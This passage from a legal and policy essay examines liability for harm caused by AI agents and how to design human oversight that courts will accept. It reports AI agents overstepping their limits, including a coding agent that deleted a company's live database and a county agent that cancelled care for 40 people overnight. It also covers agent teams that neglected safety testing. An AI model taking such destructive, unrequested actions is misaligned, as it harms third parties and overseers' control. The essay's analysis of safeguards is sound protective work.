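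Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors to take the broader view and treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Publicity also changes the standard, because after the incidents of 2026 a company will struggle to convince a jury that it had no idea an agent might do damage nobody asked for. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems reasonable now may look negligent once industry standards settle.

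A negligence standard rewards deployers who test and supervise their systems, but it does not cover harm that occurs despite those precautions. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

Some invented figures show why that matters. An AI agent saves a company $24,000 a year but, left unsupervised, causes outsiders an average of $50,000 of harm a year. A confirmation step costs $20,000 a year and reduces the average harm to $5,000.

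| | Company pays nothing for harm that careful use still causes (negligence) | Company pays for all harm (strict liability) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the agent | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost of the confirmation step | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Compensation for the remaining harm | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Company's gain | $4,000 | −$1,000 |

Under negligence, the company adds the step because spending $20,000 to avoid $45,000 of harm is reasonable. It keeps the agent and gains $4,000, while outsiders lose $5,000. Under strict liability, the company would have to bear that $5,000 itself, so it would drop the agent, which does slightly more harm than good. If the agent saved $40,000, the company would keep it under either rule, and the choice of rule would only decide who bears the $5,000. So the case against negligence is strongest for agents that save little and can still do serious damage when carefully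 run.

### Strict liability for the deployer

Strict liability means having to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. Schneier and Sanders come close to this position. They would hold deployers to what their AI agents do and accept that some services would become unprofitable. Strict liability would help the 40 people whose care the county's software cancelled overnight, even if the county had been careful.

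American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when done with reasonable care. Ordering helmets and most office work do not fit that description. Courts would find it hard to extend the category to software that millions of people use, so a general rule of strict liability for AI agents would probably need legislation.

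The best objection to strict liability is that it could push companies towards more dangerous alternatives. Suppose that careful clerks make a harmful mistake in three of every 1,000 files, and carefully run software makes one in the same number. If the company must pay for the software's mistakes but not the clerks', it has a reason to keep the clerks, although they make three times as many. Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should owe less care by switching from a person to an AI agent does not justify owing much more. Supporters could reply that one software error can repeat across thousands of files before anyone notices. That is a good argument for strict liability for systems that act at that scale, but a weak one for a small business such as a bicycle shop.

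### Liability for the developer

A third proposal is to make the company that built the model pay. Claimants could already seek this under existing law by alleging that an agent was defectively designed, lacked adequate safeguards or came without proper warnings about its limits, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's analysis. Florida's attorney general has used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI, PYMNTS reports.

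The developer can retrain a model that tends to ignore restrictions, which a small deployer such as a bicycle shop cannot do. The developer can also spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, and it probably has more money than the deployer.

The best objection comes from the PocketOS case. How much damage an agent can do depends largely on the access other people give it, and narrower credentials or a 48-hour delay on deletions would have limited the loss whatever the model did. Those choices were up to PocketOS and Railway. If the developer always paid, deployers would have less reason to make them carefully. A statute could meet part of this objection by letting the developer recover the deployer's share of the damages, as California already allows between defendants who jointly cause an injury.

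A statute that protected only third parties would also need to define them carefully. The car rental firms appear to be third parties, but PocketOS was using Anthropic's model and might not be protected. In the testing incidents the developer was also the deployer, so the statute would not change who pays. It could still help the companies whose systems were breached if they no longer had to prove carelessness.

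## Designing human oversight that a court will credit

Human review does not change whose act an output is, but it can help a deployer prove that it took reasonable care, or that a clinician really made a decision when an insurance plan's terms required one to. It can also lower the risk of a wrong decision, which matters for due process. In each case a court will ask what the reviewer actually did, and a policy requiring "a human in the loop" is very weak evidence of that.

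### Uber's review team in Kraków

Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in SCHUFA, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The restriction does not apply if an employee takes a real part in the decision, so companies have a strong reason to argue that one did.

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Uber said that software applying dozens of rules had flagged suspicious activity and that two members of its risk team had then made each decision, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Internal protocols required the team members to look for other facts that would confirm or rule out fraud. In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's account of the team's role, which the drivers had not contested (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

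On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that account for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the Kraków team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided what to do. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the driver's account, and that was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

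The Kraków team may have been conscientious, but Uber could not prove it. In the humanities grants case, the government likewise could not name one ChatGPT answer that an official had rejected.

The interview also matters because it can bring in facts the software never had. Uber's systems suspended some drivers for taking unnecessary detours, but a driver may know the usual road was closed. A phone call to Ms Ortega would have brought out her latest hospital stay. BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer needs all the relevant data and the authority and competence to change the decision. The person affected must also have a real chance to give their side first. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority proposed similar guidance, under which reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when warranted (PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines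 Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers meaningful information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used in automated decisions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The order was about disclosure, not about whether Ola could use the scores. But it suggests that a company should not concentrate all its review on dismissals, because scores can affect a driver's income long before a dismissal. The court similarly treated Uber's changing prices as a series of decisions that together determine what a driver earns.

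Uber did not comply with the April order, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)). In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case that began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The regulator found no human involvement in temporary blocks for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings (the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation (Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It says it will appeal (Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026)). If the fine stands, human review of only the final decision will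 not protect a company whose software stops people's income before that review.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets similar requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 14 requires the vendor to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore an output, and stop the system.

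Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 22 of the GDPR applies now, so the delay does not permit European employers to let software dismiss people. Neither law binds Ms Ortega's county, though her expert witness could cite Article 26 of the AI Act as a description of careful practice.

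### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies call for. Laws and courts, by contrast, tend to assume that a competent reviewer with enough authority will notice errors. Green also concluded that the promise of human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

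Later experiments mostly support him. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The choices were hypothetical, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee may take more care. Even so, an employer cannot assume that a recruiter will correct a biased recommendation.

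Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. Because these averages include the three cases with sound advice, the effect on the other three was probably larger.

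People who supervise AI agents have to make many more decisions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But somebody who has just approved 50 harmless requests will probably not read the next one closely. Human review is more effective if the agent needs permission only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

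### What review costs and what it misses

The spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers in the humanities grants case covered 1,162 grant descriptions. Ten minutes is enough to read a description, look into the application and write a sentence of reasons. At that rate, reviewing them all would have taken about 194 hours, or just over 12 working days for two people working eight hours a day. The officials sent most of the notices 15 working days after their first meeting with the agency on 12 March. So they had time for real review even on that schedule, and McMahon records one of them testifying that they used "pressure tactics" to speed things up.

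Even when people do review the outputs, some errors get through. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. If they read every output, they catch 30 errors and the other 20 take effect. The table compares this with other ways of using staff, again at ten minutes per output.

| What staff read | Hours | Errors caught | Errors that take effect |
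|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A random 100 | 17 | 3 | 47 |
| The 200 riskiest outputs, if these contain 40 of the errors | 33 | 24 | 26 |
| All 1,000 | 167 | 30 | 20 |
| All 1,000, read separately by two people | 333 | 42 | 8 |

Reviewing a random sample is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it protects hardly anyone. Concentrating on the riskiest outputs saves most of the review time, provided that the deployer can tell which those are. The last row assumes that the two reviewers miss different errors. If a file summary leaves out a hospital stay, as Ms Ortega's did, and both reviewers read only the summary, both will miss the omission.

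A low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer in this example overrules only 30 outputs in 1,000, or 3%. There is about a 30% chance that such a reviewer overrules none of 40 outputs. Over 1,000 outputs, the chance is practically zero, so a deployer with a long record and no overrides needs a very good explanation.

### Using AI agents to check AI agents

A deployer that cannot spare 167 hours may want software to do the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task they had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program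 could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

The teams mostly chose worse than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the two weakest. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the work. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix the harm once they noticed it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

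Making one coder the safety lead, with power to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everybody worked best. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The combination of a safety lead and a specification also did best when the agents built a news recommender, although the three behaviours explained less of the gap there.

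The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its safety lead was an AI agent. It is therefore good evidence about how to arrange software that checks software, but only suggestive about how to organise staff. A court also cannot hold the lead agent responsible, so the deployer still needs a named person in charge of it.

### Seven steps and the signs that they are failing

1. Choose and test the tool for the task. A vendor's accuracy figure may come from very different files, so the deployer should run the tool on its own past cases, where it already knows the right answer. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, argues that a language model may be unsuitable for a task if officials have no practical way of telling whether its output is accurate. The step is failing if nobody on the staff can give the error rate for this task, or if the last test is older than the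 current version of the model.

2. Define the criterion before anyone sees an output. In the grants case nobody defined DEI, so ChatGPT's unknown idea of it became the test. The law firm Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* advises companies to control who may write prompts and to involve people who know the subject. One warning sign is that two experienced employees who apply the written criterion to the same file often disagree. Another is that staff keep rewording the prompt until the totals suit them.

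3. Limit what the agent may do. As PocketOS found when its coding agent deleted the live database, a permission that the agent does not have works better than an instruction not to use one. A deployer should worry if the agent's account can do things that its task never requires, or if staff respond to every refused request by widening its access.

4. Review before the output takes effect. The reviewer needs the original records, enough time and the power to say no. WinnResidential's leasing agents had none of the details of Mikhail Arroyo's record, so they could not have judged it sensibly. Approval times shorter than the time it takes to open the file are the clearest sign of trouble. A growing backlog is an earlier one, because reviewers who are behind start to skim.

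5. Record the prompts, outputs and overrides. The record should include the model's version, what the reviewer opened and the reason for accepting or rejecting the output. The final decision-maker should also know which parts came from software, which the agency's acting chairman in the grants case did not. A simple test is to pick one decision from last month and try to reconstruct it. If staff have to guess, a court would have to guess too.

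6. Keep a way to stop the system and reverse what it did. Reviewers will miss some errors, and an error that lasts a day usually does much less harm than one that lasts a year. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions is a good example. A stop button that nobody has tried may not work, and a reversal process that needs the vendor's help may take too long.

7. Name the person responsible. When several people each handle one part, each can assume that somebody else is checking the whole. The named person must be able to stop the system without asking permission. If that person learns about a failure from a customer or a journalist, the arrangement exists only on paper.

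### Whether closer control creates liability

A cautious lawyer might advise the county against some of this, because control is part of the legal definition of agency. The more closely a deployer directs its vendor, the easier it is to argue that the vendor is its agent and that the deployer is liable for the vendor's wrongs.

The risk of an agency claim is usually small, because the output already counts as the deployer's under the instrument rule, and the claim would add only liability for mistakes by the vendor's own people. Exercising less control would not reliably avoid the claim, since the right to control can be enough even if nobody uses it. The deployer can reduce the risk by controlling results and access and leaving the vendor to decide how its engineers work. An indemnity can cover some of the remaining risk.

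The objection is stronger for a vendor that runs agents on its customers' behalf. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity might control its shopping assistant enough to count as the user. If Perplexity approved every purchase itself, the argument that it is the user would be stronger. But evidence of control is often evidence of care too, and an injured outsider is most likely to sue for negligence. A vendor that withdrew its supervision to look less like the user would give up its best defence to that claim.

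### Whether records help the other side

A company's own records can cause it to lose a case. The prompts and the copied explanations were the plaintiffs' best evidence in the grants litigation, and Sidley warns companies to assume that an opponent may obtain any prompt or output. Keeping fewer records reduces what a company has to hand over.

A deployer may escape punishment for gaps in its records. As McMahon explained, the federal rule on lost electronic evidence lets a judge tell a jury to presume the evidence was unfavorable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it. Carelessness is not enough, though a judge may order milder measures if the loss harmed the other side.

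But a deployer that relies on human review must be able to prove that the review happened. Uber had a review team and protocols, and plausibly described how they worked, but it lost because it could not point to actual cases. Keeping few records also does not keep the facts out of court. In the grants case, officials had to describe their methods under oath, and plaintiffs often have their own evidence, such as a screenshot of a chatbot's answer or a letter giving a false reason. A deployer should therefore change any prompt it would be embarrassed to have disclosed.

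Some material can stay confidential, as Workday's bias tests did, unless the company relies on it in its defence. It is better for the company to keep ordinary operating records it is willing to show, and to seek legal advice separately. Staff should record facts and reasons in the operating records and leave out speculation about liability.

The deployer should also decide in advance how long to keep its records. The AI Act's six months is too short for most American disputes, because people often have two or three years to sue. Once a lawsuit looks likely, the deployer has to suspend its normal deletion schedule.

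### A procedure for the county's agent

Suppose the county keeps its newer AI agent but uses it only to prepare yearly home care reassessments, about 60 a week. The county could adopt the following procedure.

1. The head of home care is responsible for the agent, with a deputy for absences. Either can switch it off without asking anyone.

2. Before the agent handles a live case, it assesses 300 past files on which two experienced caseworkers separately reached the same answer. At least 50 involve a recent hospital stay. The head sets the acceptable error rate before seeing the results and checks whether the errors fall more heavily on any group. Staff repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the county changes the prompt.

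3. A caseworker and the county's lawyer write the prompt from the benefit regulations. It asks what help the person needs and requires the agent to name the document behind each statement. Only the head can approve a change.

4. The agent can read case files and save drafts in a separate folder. It has no access to the payments database and cannot send letters.

5. A caseworker reads the original records, phones the claimant and writes down a provisional view before opening the agent's draft. This takes about 30 minutes a case, or 30 hours a week, which two caseworkers share. Nobody decides more than ten cases in a day.

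6. The caseworker makes the decision and enters any change in the payments database. If care is to fall, the letter gives the facts relied on, the reason, the way to correct a mistake and the deadline for appealing. Care continues until that deadline has passed and, if the claimant appeals, until the hearing officer decides.

7. The county keeps the prompt, the model's version, the draft, the caseworker's provisional view, the note of the call and the reasons for the decision. It keeps them for five years, or longer if a lawsuit looks likely.

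8. Each month the head slips ten invented files with known mistakes into the queue, and removes them before they can affect anyone. The caseworkers should catch at least eight. A team that really catches only 60% of errors would still pass about one month in six, so the head also adds up the results every quarter. Such a team would catch 24 out of 30 only about 2% of the time.

9. The head stops the agent if the caseworkers fail the quarterly check, if hearing officers reverse three decisions for the same reason, or if the log shows the agent trying to do something outside its task. Staff then recheck every decision since the last successful test and restore any care that the county should not have cut. Twice a year they practise doing this with invented cases.

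If the agent tries one night to cancel care for 40 people who were never on any list, it fails because it has no access to the payments database. The log records the attempt, the head switches the agent off in the morning, and the 40 carers arrive as usual.
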